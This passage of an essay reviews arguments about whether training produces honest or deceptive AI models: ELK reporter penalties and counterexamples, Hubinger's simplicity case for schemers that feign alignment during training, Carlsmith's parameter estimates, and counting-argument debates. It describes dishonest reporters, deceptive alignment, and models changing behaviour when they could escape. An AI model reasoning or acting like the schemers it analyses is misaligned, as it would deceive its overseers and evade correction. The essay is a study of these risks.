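"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for how far into the predictor's calculation it has to read. The simulator needs the predicted video, which comes at the very end, while the theft itself may appear much earlier. If a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the simulator must wait to learn whether the screen will rip. The penalty can favor a dishonest reporter, however, if a very competent thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. The predictor can then establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it knows whether the diamond really is. A reporter that stops as soon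 as it can establish either one finishes sooner than an honest reporter, but it says the diamond is safe even if the thief goes on to take it.

Another possible penalty applies to reporters that work with many predictors. A translator depends on the details of one particular predictor. It might, for instance, check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would be meaningless in a different net. The human simulator, however, works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. A dishonest reporter can avoid this penalty by storing a description of one predictor and answering nonsense for any other. This adds little complexity when the predictor has a short description, which a net that follows a few laws of physics might have even if it has an enormous number of variables.

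The last penalty applies to suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose some innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same spot in memory, corrupts the camera 49% of the time, and the system successfully defends the diamond 1% of the time. The diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. People don't know that the action matters, and they consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of all cases and a safe diamond in another 25%, and almost never both. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, with no connection between the two. Penalizing the strange negative correlation between the simulator's reports would favor the translator.

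To evade consistency checks, a dishonest reporter has to identify where human expectations are wrong and adjust its answers. Running the full predictor many times to do this would take a lot of computation. But a model only twice the size of the human's might find the same errors, and if the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's model, running the smaller model would add almost no computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues described their own case against consistency checks as far from watertight.

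### What the prize entries added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the ELK report, asked the public for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 56 of them. Many proposals relied on the observation that the human simulator gives the same answer in two worlds that look alike on camera, whereas the translator's answer depends on what happened. It therefore seems natural to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

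The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the outcome of a random choice. The reporter works out which worlds a person would consider possible given the video, then uses the seed to pick one and answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary greatly with the predictor's state but have nothing to do with what the state represents. If human simulation is much shorter and faster than translation, then human simulation with a random seed is too.

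One proposal tried to keep the reporter honest by developing it gradually alongside the predictor. Training begins with a simple predictor, for which translation is easy, and produces an honest reporter for it. Training then improves the predictor a little at a time and penalizes only changes to the reporter. Many machine learning researchers hope for something like this, since staying honest should take a smaller update than becoming dishonest. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of representing the world, as if it had tracked moving objects in the Game of Life and then began to track cells as well. The reporter would then need an entirely new translation, even if the predictor hardly uses the new representation yet, and the human simulator may be the smaller addition. This objection depends on how suddenly real networks change their representations,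 which is a question for experiments.

The researcher Leo Gao raised a more general difficulty that applies to many of these proposals. Suppose two predictors output identical videos, but only one has worked out that a picture is hiding the theft. An honest reporter must give different answers for the two. A rule that ranks reporters only by their own length or speed ranks them the same way for both predictors, so it can't be relied on to select the honest one for each. The rule has to take the predictor into account. Training on labels already does this to some extent, because a translator built for one predictor would probably produce nonsense when attached to another, and people would notice. Gao's point applies to the choice among reporters that still fit the labels equally well.

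### Assuming the worst generalization

All these counterexamples come from what Christiano and colleagues describe as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a plausible situation, even an unlikely one, where that training would produce a bad reporter. If gradient descent might produce the human simulator in such a situation, the strategy has failed and the builder has to start again. The researchers use this approach because they fear that a training method tested on today's systems could stop working soon after AI systems surpass humans, leaving little time to replace it. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

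A failure in this game therefore means only that nobody has a guarantee that training will avoid a human simulator, not that training would produce one.

In comments on a draft Cotra wrote in early 2021, she and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much these two claims differ. She had written that conceptual alignment work assumes "pessimal" generalization. Yudkowsky found the word strange because he thought the assumption accurately described everyone's experience with machine learning so far, at least if generalizing means learning the concept a human would have learned. Cotra answered that she meant the word technically. If many generalizations fit the training data equally well, the pessimal one is the worst for humans, so assuming it means assuming the worst case, even if that case is also very probable. She added that many machine learning researchers would deny that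 it is probable and would point to how often networks generalize as people do. Those arguments had not convinced her, but she remained uncertain.

Another participant objected that, taken literally, the assumption would imply that the language model GPT-3 is secretly sadistic, since presumably some setting of its weights would fit the data and make it so. Cotra agreed that nobody assumes this and said she had in mind Christiano's practice of looking for any plausible way to fail, so much depends on what counts as plausible. Yudkowsky's remark, by contrast, is a claim about how networks usually generalize, and neither the worst-case method nor comparing description lengths can support it.

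### Where each prior enters

The tie between the two reporters follows from how people make the labels, and the advantage that labeling mistakes give the simulator follows from the loss. Neither result depends on an assumption about simplicity or speed. The worst-case method assumes only that training could favor the simulator.

The claim that training will probably find the simulator, because the predictor already models humans, depends on a length prior. Without one, the 9,000-bit difference in Christiano's example doesn't matter. The pay-for-itself construction also needs a length prior and some limit on how long the trained network may run. Without that limit, the ordinary prior could find the same savings through its own enormous search.

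Speed matters both to the hope that a translator wins by reusing the predictor's inference and to the penalty on reading late parts of the calculation, but favoring speed doesn't reliably favor honesty. In the Game of Life example, the translator has to compare a pattern cell by cell, so for large objects it is both longer and slower than the simulator. The random-seed reporter beats a translator under a simplicity or speed prior only where human simulation already scores better under that prior.

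Developers would add the penalties deliberately, so unlike the other arguments, this approach doesn't require gradient descent to prefer short or fast programs by itself. It does require gradient descent to find the reporter with the lowest total, and the penalty to measure the property the argument relies on. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing complexity using the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. This is easy to compute, but it is not a program length, and a reporter with a short description could still need large weights.

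## The argument that simple goals favor scheming models

Whole models that act in the world can tie on training loss, just as two reporters can. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training so that it can later pursue goals its trainers did not intend. Training would change it if it misbehaved, so throughout training it does what a well-intentioned model would do, and the loss can't separate the two. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argues that a bias toward short descriptions breaks the tie in the schemer's favor, because a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one.

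### Three kinds of model and one sum

Hubinger assumes that trainers keep finding and fixing mistakes until no model can do well without fully understanding what they want. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, so the agent just learned to go right. Moving the coin during training fixes that mistake.

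Three kinds of model would still pass. An internally aligned model has the trainers' objective as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model uses a rule, such as "follow this person's instructions", to find out what to pursue. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother. A deceptively aligned model, his term for a schemer, pursues something unrelated, such as gold coins in the distant future, and behaves well because it has worked out that doing so will get it more coins later.

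To compare their lengths, Hubinger splits each model into parts:

C(model) = C(world model) + C(optimization procedure) + C(goal)

Here C is the number of bits needed to write a part down. The world model holds the network's knowledge, and the optimization procedure finds actions that achieve a given goal. Every model that passes needs the same knowledge and ability to plan, so Hubinger treats those terms as equal and compares only the goals.

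The internally aligned model has to contain the trainers' entire objective. The corrigibly aligned model needs only a rule that leads to the objective, but the rule has to work in every training situation, just as a duckling raised by people would need a longer rule than "follow the first thing you see" to find its mother. Both descriptions grow as the objective becomes more complicated. The schemer's goal can be whatever takes the fewest bits, as long as it gives the model a reason to behave well now. If the three goals took 5,000, 500 and 50 bits (invented figures), the schemer's description would be 450 bits shorter than the corrigibly aligned model's, however large the parts they share. Hubinger concludes that the schemer has the shortest description when the objective is complicated enough.

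The schemer's goal must also concern the long term, which *Scheming AIs* defines as the time after the episode ends. An episode is the period in which an action's consequences can affect the weight updates. If an agent is rewarded for the coins it collects in ten minutes, "get coins in the next ten minutes" and "get coins over all time" may earn exactly the same reward. Training then puts no direct pressure on the model to stop caring about coins after ten minutes.

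A listener at Hubinger's talk objected that the schemer should be the more complicated model, since it has a goal and must also work out what the trainers want. Hubinger answered by distinguishing weights from activations, the temporary values a network computes while it runs. He said the schemer works out the trainers' wishes in its activations each time it runs, using knowledge that every good model has. This takes computing time, which would count against the schemer under a speed penalty, but it doesn't lengthen the description of the weights.

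The argument is weaker when the objective is simple, as it may be for a model that only predicts text. In the comments, Hubinger put the chance of schemers at about 80% if transformative AI first comes from reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments, and at about 30% if it first comes from GPT-style language modeling. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

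He was also unsure how large the schemer's advantage is. He thought a fairly modest change to training, such as combining several models, might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, but an advantage of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

### How much a simple goal saves

Carlsmith tries to estimate the size of this advantage. He first separates three things people might mean when they call a schemer simple. Rewriting simplicity is measured by the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. Hubinger uses this notion, which again raises the problem of choosing a language. Carlsmith usually uses parameter simplicity instead, which is measured by the number of weights that encode the algorithm.

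Trivial simplicity just means high prior probability. If half the people in a town are men, "the murderer is a man" needs only one bit of evidence, and "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" needs more. In the same way, someone who already believes that most well-performing models are schemers can call "training produces a schemer" a simple hypothesis. That kind of simplicity applies to schemers as a group, but Hubinger's calculation requires a particular schemer to have a shorter program, or to use fewer weights, than a particular non-schemer.

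Carlsmith's first estimate asks how many parameters a schemer could save by not storing a complicated concept such as honesty in its goal. He assumes a model with a trillion parameters that devotes at most 1% of them to concepts of this complexity, and that knows at least 10,000 such concepts:

1% of 10^12 parameters = 10^10 parameters

10^10 parameters / 10^4 concepts = 10^6 parameters per concept

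If the simplest schemer's goal takes a single parameter, the schemer saves 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative. With 500,000 concepts, about the number of words in a large dictionary, each would take only 20,000 parameters. But the calculation gives an average, so honesty could take more than a million parameters if it is an unusually complex concept. The calculation also assumes that each concept has its own weights, but concepts may share them.

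Even so, the estimate probably overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to understand what its trainers want and give it to them. All the models therefore store the concept in their world models, and the goal only has to include a reference to it, which Hubinger calls a pointer. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has learned the concepts of pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take far more parameters to represent, but once the model has both concepts, it is not obvious that making *wabi-sabi* the goal takes more parameters than making pleasure the goal.

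A schemer's goal might be simpler to specify than the trainers' objective if the model stores its concepts in something like a numbered list. Suppose the trainers' objective is at position 12,634 and some goal that would produce a schemer is among the first 100. Writing 12,634 takes 14 binary digits, while any number up to 100 takes at most 7, so specifying the schemer's goal takes at least 7 fewer bits. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make the simplicity argument, although he doesn't want to rely on the picture of a list.

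His second estimate limits how much a pointer could save. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, that could serve as goals. Fifty binary digits are enough to give each one a different label, so in a reasonably efficient code the average pointer takes no more than 50 bits. If the simplest goal that doesn't lead to scheming has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then

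maximum saving = 50 parameters

50 / 10^12 = 1 part in 20 billion

The result hardly depends on the number of concepts. If there were only a trillion, one for each parameter, 40 bits would be enough to point to any of them. The result depends much more on the assumption that the model needs only a pointer, because the weights that already represent a concept can also make the model pursue it. Carlsmith finds this plausible, but he describes the whole area as uncertain and expects a full version of the calculation to be tricky.

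Fifty parameters in a trillion are negligible on the capacity reading, because 50 spare parameters will hardly lower the loss, but the same number can make an enormous difference on the selection reading. If training returns each fitting program with a probability proportional to 2^(−length), a program 50 bits shorter than another is about a million billion times as likely, and even the 7 bits from the numbered list give odds of 128 to 1. Carlsmith declines to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, so his estimates are a good reply only to someone who relies on the capacity reading. Someone who takes the 2^(−length) prior literally can accept every figure and still expect a schemer.

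Carlsmith also argues that long odds against a non-scheming model need not matter much. Suppose the odds are 2^100 to 1 in favor of a schemer, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the range of possible goals. Then 100 extra steps would be enough to reach a model that doesn't scheme, and a very large training run may have more than a million. But if both models get exactly the same loss, as Hubinger assumes, the data don't push those steps toward the non-scheming model.

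### Whether the concept is there to point to

Robert Kirk had raised the point about pointers in 2022, in the comments on Hubinger's post. A schemer's world model must contain a full description of the training objective and a pointer to it that the schemer can use in planning. An aligned model with the same world model can use the same pointer as its goal, so the two goals are about equally long. If the schemer's world model instead contains something the aligned model's lacks, the world models no longer cancel when the two models' total lengths are compared.

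According to a commenter whom he persuaded in conversation, Hubinger's answer is that a strong enough simplicity bias would also shrink the world model. The weights might hold little more than the laws of physics, and the model would work out everything else while running, including that its trainers exist. The weights would then contain no concept of the trainers' objective that a goal could refer to. An aligned model would need extra bits to specify how to find the objective among its own conclusions, while a schemer would need only some simple goal and its general ability to plan.

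This answer is consistent, but it makes the argument depend on a much more extreme picture of training. A network with a fixed number of layers can't deduce human society from physics every time it runs. Language models also learn from human writing from the start. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current systems must understand words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early in development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. It acknowledges that a model can understand a concept without caring about it. Still, for models that store human concepts in their weights, Kirk's objection seems right to me, and the saving is at most the difference between two pointers.

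### The machinery of scheming

When the saving is this small, the terms that supposedly cancel out matter. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when it would be safe to stop cooperating. Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning might take extra parameters as well as time. If the simpler goal saves 50 parameters but the reasoning requires 51, the schemer is more complex overall.

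Hubinger would say that the reasoning adds no complexity, because any model capable of hard tasks already has a general procedure for finding means to ends. With a long-term goal, such a model would use that procedure to work out on its own that good behavior serves the goal. This is plausible for a model with one general planner that works equally well on any goal. It is less plausible for a model that has learned many separate planning habits, each suited to a type of task, because none of those habits might be useful for planning against its trainers.

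Kirk doubted that extending a goal into the future is as easy as Hubinger supposes. A model has to be able to plan over long periods, or at least represent them, before it can have a goal about them. Some of what it learns, such as wrapping up when time is running out, may make sense only within a task, and it isn't clear what the long-term version would be. A model that just pursues the training objective might manage with a less capable planner.

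The schemer may also need to know more about itself than an aligned model does. *Scheming AIs* treats situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and how its developers train it, as a likely result of training advanced assistants. An assistant that answers someone's email and schedules appointments has to know the time, who the user is and what it can do itself, so an aligned assistant would need this knowledge too. It is less clear that a model that only writes code needs it, so a schemer trained for that task might need a larger world model than an aligned model would. The extra knowledge could be slight, though, because a model might conclude that, whatever it is and whatever the date, performing well now and gaining power later would serve its goals better.

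None of these writers quantifies the extra machinery. It is therefore unclear whether scheming models are simpler overall, because a few dozen parameters are too few to settle a comparison between systems with a trillion.

### Goals that have nothing to do with training

Simplicity arguments also imply that if training selects very strongly for simple goals, and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith supposes for illustration that this goal is "maximize hydrogen". A model trained entirely on collecting gold coins should then end up with that goal, even if hydrogen played no part in its tasks.

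Carlsmith is skeptical of this prediction, and most stories about schemers avoid it. In a typical one, a model that has learned to collect gold coins comes to want gold over all time. Hubinger tells the same story in a separate argument, about training in which the outcome depends on what the network learned first. A simplicity bias could produce this result if concepts that come up often in training are simpler for the model to pursue. But the trainers' objective and the reward come up constantly, so they would become simpler as well, and the schemer would lose some or all of its advantage.

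The argument also conflicts with the schemer's motive for behaving well, which is partly to keep training from changing its goal. If training continues to simplify goals that make no difference to behavior, behaving well won't protect any goal except the simplest. A model that understands this may see no point in scheming. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger replies that the model might reason that the inductive biases could turn out to favor it, in which case it had better also have a low loss. Carlsmith doubts that a model would reason this way if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest.

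I don't think the hydrogen example refutes the simplicity argument, since it shows only that the argument has a conclusion most people find hard to believe. In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a case for something close to that conclusion, though he did not fully endorse it. He argued that increasingly intelligent systems would come to want to fill the universe with some tiny, meaningless pattern. He starts from the idea that intelligence involves compression, as when a scientific law replaces many separate observations with one rule. He expects a similar pressure to compress everything a very intelligent system represents, including its goals. He thinks the simplest goals apply everywhere and add up the value of many small, independent pieces, as the goal of making as many copies of a pattern as possible does.

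Ngo's argument doesn't require gradient descent to find the shortest program at the outset, and a model might start with good goals. Once it behaves well for strategic reasons, its behavior hardly depends on its final goals, so any pressure toward simpler representations can gradually simplify those goals without affecting its performance. He compares this to how some utilitarian philosophers replace honesty, dignity and kindness with the single aim of maximizing pleasure, but still act much as before in everyday life.

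One critic objected that a shorter representation of a goal is not a simpler goal. A system that has to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers up to ten can write its goal more briefly once it acquires the concept of an even number, but it will choose exactly the same numbers. Ngo replied that better concepts often don't fit an old goal so neatly. Someone who wants to reach the edge of the Earth and then learns that the Earth is round can keep that goal only by constructing an elaborate imaginary world, and would more naturally replace it with something like going into space. This seems a fair answer for goals that rest on a mistake. It shows that learning can change a goal, but "going into space" is not obviously any closer to a tiny repeated pattern than "reaching the edge" was.

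Ngo acknowledged that compressed knowledge is slow to use. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution doesn't forget the facts about animals that it explains, because deriving them again would take too long. Ngo therefore weakened his premise, claiming only that intelligent systems organize their knowledge under a few general principles. He also considered whether goals are under less pressure to be simple than beliefs, since beliefs have to match the world. Carlsmith makes a similar point about gradient descent. If it favors simple functions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, that explains why a network would learn simple beliefs. It doesn't explain why the network would learn simple goals, because there is no true goal to match, at least unless some form of moral realism is correct.

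Ngo answers that goals and beliefs are hard to tell apart, because wanting something as a means to an end is much like believing that it would help. He adds that a system with many conflicting goals has a practical reason to organize them. This reason would affect how a capable system revises its goals on reflection, which is a different process from selecting a network by the length of its description.

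### Models without a separate goal

If goals and beliefs can't be separated, Hubinger's sum doesn't work, because it requires a goal that can be replaced without changing the rest of the model. He presented the division as a convenient picture and said that real systems would probably be messy. But without the division, there is no reason to expect the other terms to cancel, so the comparison would be between entire networks. Nobody knows how to estimate the difference in their lengths to within 10,000 bits, let alone 50.

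The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, does not rely on a single goal component. It is a way to work out which cognitive patterns, meaning any processes inside a system that influence its actions, lead to actions that cause training to preserve those patterns. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three prominent answers. Fitness-seekers aim to be selected, or aim for something closely connected with selection, such as reward. Schemers aim to be selected because selection will give them power to use for some other purpose. Kludges are collections of narrower motivations that work well in training, such as telling users what they want to hear or writing code that handles only the cases in a test.

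If there is one best way to behave in training, the best patterns of each type all produce it. Selection by behavior therefore leaves the same sort of tie that Hubinger started from, and some prior over motivations has to break it. A prior that favors short descriptions may well count against a kludge, because each narrow motivation takes bits to specify, and Hubinger's endless testing would make the list of motivations very long. But real training covers a limited range of situations, and gradient descent could build a kludge in small pieces, each of which lowers the loss. A preference for short descriptions could thus favor quite different motivations than a preference for what is easy to reach in small steps.

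After training, a system that coherently seeks reward may find new and dangerous ways to get it when it becomes more capable, whereas a system with a bundle of habits fitted to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. Many current systems exploit flaws in how their trainers score them, but the later post warns against inferring a motive from this behavior alone.

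The same post says that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection and deliberation, which may be the main cause of AI motivations. It also says that motivations will probably change during use as systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another, much as culture has shaped human motives that natural selection doesn't explain. If so, even a correct account of which goals training favors would describe only a system's initial motivations.

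## Counting arguments and the comparison with overfitting

A schemer's goal can be simple, and a schemer could have any of a great many goals. Carlsmith thinks this variety underlies most of the other arguments for expecting schemers. Arguments that rely on it are called counting arguments, and the dispute over them is about what to count.

### The strict and the hazy argument

Suppose trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. To earn high reward, a model that isn't a schemer needs a goal close to what they reward, such as gold coins in this episode, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with gold coins. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that extends beyond the episode. So there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward. The strict counting argument concludes that, other things equal, SGD will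 select a schemer.

Carlsmith sets out this argument but doesn't base his own view on it. Even if more of the possible models are schemers, training will probably produce one only if SGD is about equally likely to pick any of the models. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob chose at random, he is probably at a Chinese restaurant, but if he prefers Mexican food, the ratio hardly matters. SGD could likewise favor or disfavor schemers as a class, however many there are.

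Carlsmith is persuaded by a different version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong additional reason to think training won't select a schemer. The number of goals matters in this argument, but it doesn't determine a probability. A model might also behave well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith doesn't give that possibility similar weight, because it requires one peculiar goal. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, and worries that it may convince him only because the people around him take scheming seriously.

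### The same argument about addition

A network overfits when it matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* presents a parallel argument that networks should always overfit. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. There are therefore more ways to overfit, so SGD should select a network that overfits.

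Belrose and Pope put numbers on this with a 2022 experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible problems, and the sum can take 19,999 values, so

possible functions: 19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

functions that fit the 992 training problems: 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

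Belrose and Pope report that, among these functions that fit the training set, the share with more than 50% accuracy on the test problems was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Using logarithms, the share that solves all the remaining problems is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. If SGD sampled uniformly from the functions that fit, nobody would ever see a network learn to add, but Caballero's network did learn to solve problems outside its training set.

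The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse, because they can compute more functions, most of them bad. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones and never worse, at least when researchers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to the width. Networks generalize well even though they can represent the bad functions too. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a network for failing on held-out examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, and its solution was usually close in weight space to the bad ones.

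### Indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. They think the principle seems right for coins and dice only because people make them so that each side is equally likely. Even then, its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If every resting angle were equally likely, dice would usually stop tilted on an edge or a corner.

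*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then pick a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle). The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats a different set of options as equally likely, so the problem has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

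A commenter replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless someone built very specific information into the space. The post's author answered that only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not hard to create a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further the space being counted is from how developers actually train these systems.

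A defender of the strict argument could try to limit where the principle of indifference applies. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying it only to the factors that explain the others. If a model's goal explains its behavior, we could then spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviors. That would rule out the argument about overfitting but not the one about schemers.

Belrose and Pope reject this because they don't think goals explain behavior in that way. They think a network learns many habits tied to particular situations, and that people may then attribute a goal to it for convenience. They doubt that training would produce a separate goal component, because a planner that works for any goal has to keep information that is useless for the one it has. They also think that an explicit objective inside a system need not become the system's goal. For example, they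 imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing administrators.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that evolution also shaped whole organisms at once, and they ended up very modular. He thinks a valid counting argument exists, in which networks learn a general search procedure because it compresses a lot of data, which is also why they generalize. But he doubts that such a procedure compresses a lot of data in current architectures. Belrose later clarified that she and Pope did not mean to deny that some AI systems will fit the description of having goals. It is still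 disputed whether a goal can vary while the rest of the model stays the same. If it can't, counting goals amounts to counting patterns of behavior, which is the kind of counting that fails for addition.

### Functions and weight settings

Hubinger replied in the discussion of the essay that it refutes an argument he never made. He holds that one must never count functions, only programs or settings of a network's weights, using a prior to set how much each one contributes. This changes the answer because some functions are produced by far more settings than others.

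A very small network shows how. It has one neuron and two inputs, x1 and x2, which are each 0 or 1. It answers yes if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is greater than 0, and no otherwise. Each of w1, w2 and b can be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 27 settings. The training data consist of two examples, (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the correct answer to both is no. The answers to (1, 0) and (1, 1) are free, so four functions fit the data:

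| Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (1, 1) | Weight settings that compute it |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 12 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

If the correct rule is "always no", three of the four functions get something wrong, so counting functions gives a 75% chance of failure. Counting settings gives a 20% chance of failure, because 12 of the 15 fitting settings compute the correct rule. "Always no" has so many settings partly because, when b is −1, almost any choice of w1 and w2 keeps the sum at or below zero.

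Counting settings instead of functions makes some rules less likely, though. If the correct rule were "yes only when both inputs are 1", its chance would be 1 in 4 when counting functions and 1 in 15 when counting settings. On this account, networks generalize well only when many settings compute the intended rule. Nobody has shown whether many settings compute the behavior of a well-intentioned model or that of a schemer.

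Counting all settings equally is itself a form of indifference. One participant in the discussion preferred to weight each setting by its probability when a network is randomly initialized, and would no longer call the result a counting argument.

Hubinger's critics had some reason to think he was counting functions. His 2022 talk treated the internally aligned model as essentially unique and the other kinds as more numerous. No model is unique if we count weight settings, because different settings can compute the same function. In a layer of 100 interchangeable neurons, for example, we can reorder the neurons along with their weights in 100 × 99 × ... × 1 ways without changing what the network computes. Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level explanation. He said he would be very happy to count over real weight settings, but he doesn't think anyone understands them well enough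 to do it effectively.

### Counting programs

Hubinger instead proposed counting strings of bits. In the addition task, 1,000 bits is a generous allowance for a program that adds. A table of the 992 training answers needs at least 14,000 bits, since each answer takes about 14.3. Among all strings of 20,000 bits, about 2^19,000 begin with the adding program, and the bits after it do nothing, like comments in code. At most 2^6,000 begin with the table, though every remaining bit may change what the program does on new problems. The table therefore allows far more functions, but far more strings begin with the adding program, so this count predicts that networks will generalize.

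For schemers, Hubinger again compares only the models' objectives. Let a be the number of bits in the simplest aligned objective, l the number needed to make an objective long-term, and b the number needed to complete some particular long-term objective. For the sake of argument he grants that a is smaller than l + b, so that the aligned model is simpler than any single schemer. But the b bits can take any value, because any long-term objective will do. There are 2^b of these objectives, so the total weights are

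aligned model: 2^(−a)

all schemers together: 2^b × 2^(−(l + b)) = 2^(−l)

Schemers are together more probable than the aligned model if l is smaller than a. With the invented figures a = 30, l = 20 and b = 40, each schemer is 2^30 times less probable than the aligned model, but there are 2^40 schemers, so together they are 2^10, or 1,024, times more probable.

A commenter pointed out that this example allows only one objective that earns high reward without scheming, even though many things could correlate closely with reward. Hubinger agreed that the real comparison is more complicated. If there were 1,024 such objectives of 30 bits each, the odds in the example would be even.

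The number of schemers also matters only if training returns each program with probability proportional to its weight. If training always returned the shortest program, it would return the one with the 30-bit objective.

Hubinger thinks the main reason to worry is that networks generalize well. To him, this shows that they tend to learn simple patterns that account for a lot of data, and he thinks deception is a simple strategy of that kind. Belrose answered that a prior that favors short programs exponentially makes a substantial assumption about which programs are likely, so it is not indifferent. Hubinger pointed out that the prior comes from fair coin flips. Both are right, because equal odds for every bit produce very unequal odds for programs. That leaves Belrose's more serious objection, that none of this describes a neural network. Belrose has since said that she does not mean Solomonoff's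 prior when she talks about simplicity.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended Hubinger's reasoning in a later comment on the essay. He regards the counting and simplicity arguments as the same argument. In the counting version, "the goal is helpfulness" is one possibility, and the alternatives form a very long list that starts with "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus". In the simplicity version, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits follow it can supply the goal.

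Byrnes added that this holds for a prior that ignores running time. A speed-like bias would be evidence against scheming, because a deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and its story, though the evidence might be infinitesimal. He also accepted that most possible networks can't carry out long-term deception. But anyone asking about very powerful AI has already assumed that training produced the ability to plan, so the rarity of that ability no longer counts against schemers. A reviewer who had expected simpler goals to win replied that they had been assuming a speed-like prior and should have said so.

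### A property that would rule out both

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith grants that networks don't overfit the way the parody predicts. Some property of training must prevent it, and he asks what property would also rule out schemers. A preference for short programs rules out the table of sums, but Hubinger expects the same preference to produce schemers. Good scores on held-out examples rule out overfitting but not scheming, because a schemer would score well too.

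Belrose and Pope's most general answer is that deep learning is biased toward networks that "generalize the way humans want", because otherwise it would not be economically useful. One commenter compared this to saying that the laws of ballistics bias projectiles toward the targets people want to hit. Gunners hit their targets because they have learned to aim, and developers have similarly learned which data and designs produce the behavior they want. That skill may not help them avoid kinds of failure they haven't yet encountered.

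They also list specific biases, introduced with the words "very briefly":

- Modern deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, and scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning that a shallow network would find hard to carry out.
- Networks prefer functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape.
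- The language area of the brain resembles a trained network more than Solomonoff induction does, and it doesn't pretend to model language while pursuing some hidden objective.

Any of these might be the property Carlsmith asks for, but Belrose and Pope assert each in a sentence or two and leave the details for a later post. They don't estimate how much depth scheming requires, or show that a preference for smooth functions in small networks still constrains how a large language model responds to a cue. A commenter argued that the points about depth and smoothness apply at most to a single pass through the network. Language models in use already reason in long chains over many passes, and a different prompt can change their behavior dramatically. Belrose replied that training shapes every pass to mimic patterns in the data, so a model will scheme only where the data make scheming likely.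 She and Pope regard training by reward as a kind of imitation too, but a model trained this way learns from its own successful attempts, which may include strategies that no human demonstrated.

Belrose and Pope also reject the hazy counting argument. They argue that there seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit too, yet anyone who gave overfitting substantial weight would have been wrong. Returning to the restaurant example, Carlsmith replies that if an area has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, we should take seriously the possibility that Bob went to a Chinese one, even if he didn't choose at random. Carlsmith adds that if training does disfavor schemers, it would be better to argue for that directly, because good evidence of it could outweigh any counting argument. In the same way, overfitting was a reasonable worry until experiments showed that large networks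 usually avoid it.

### Which versions remain

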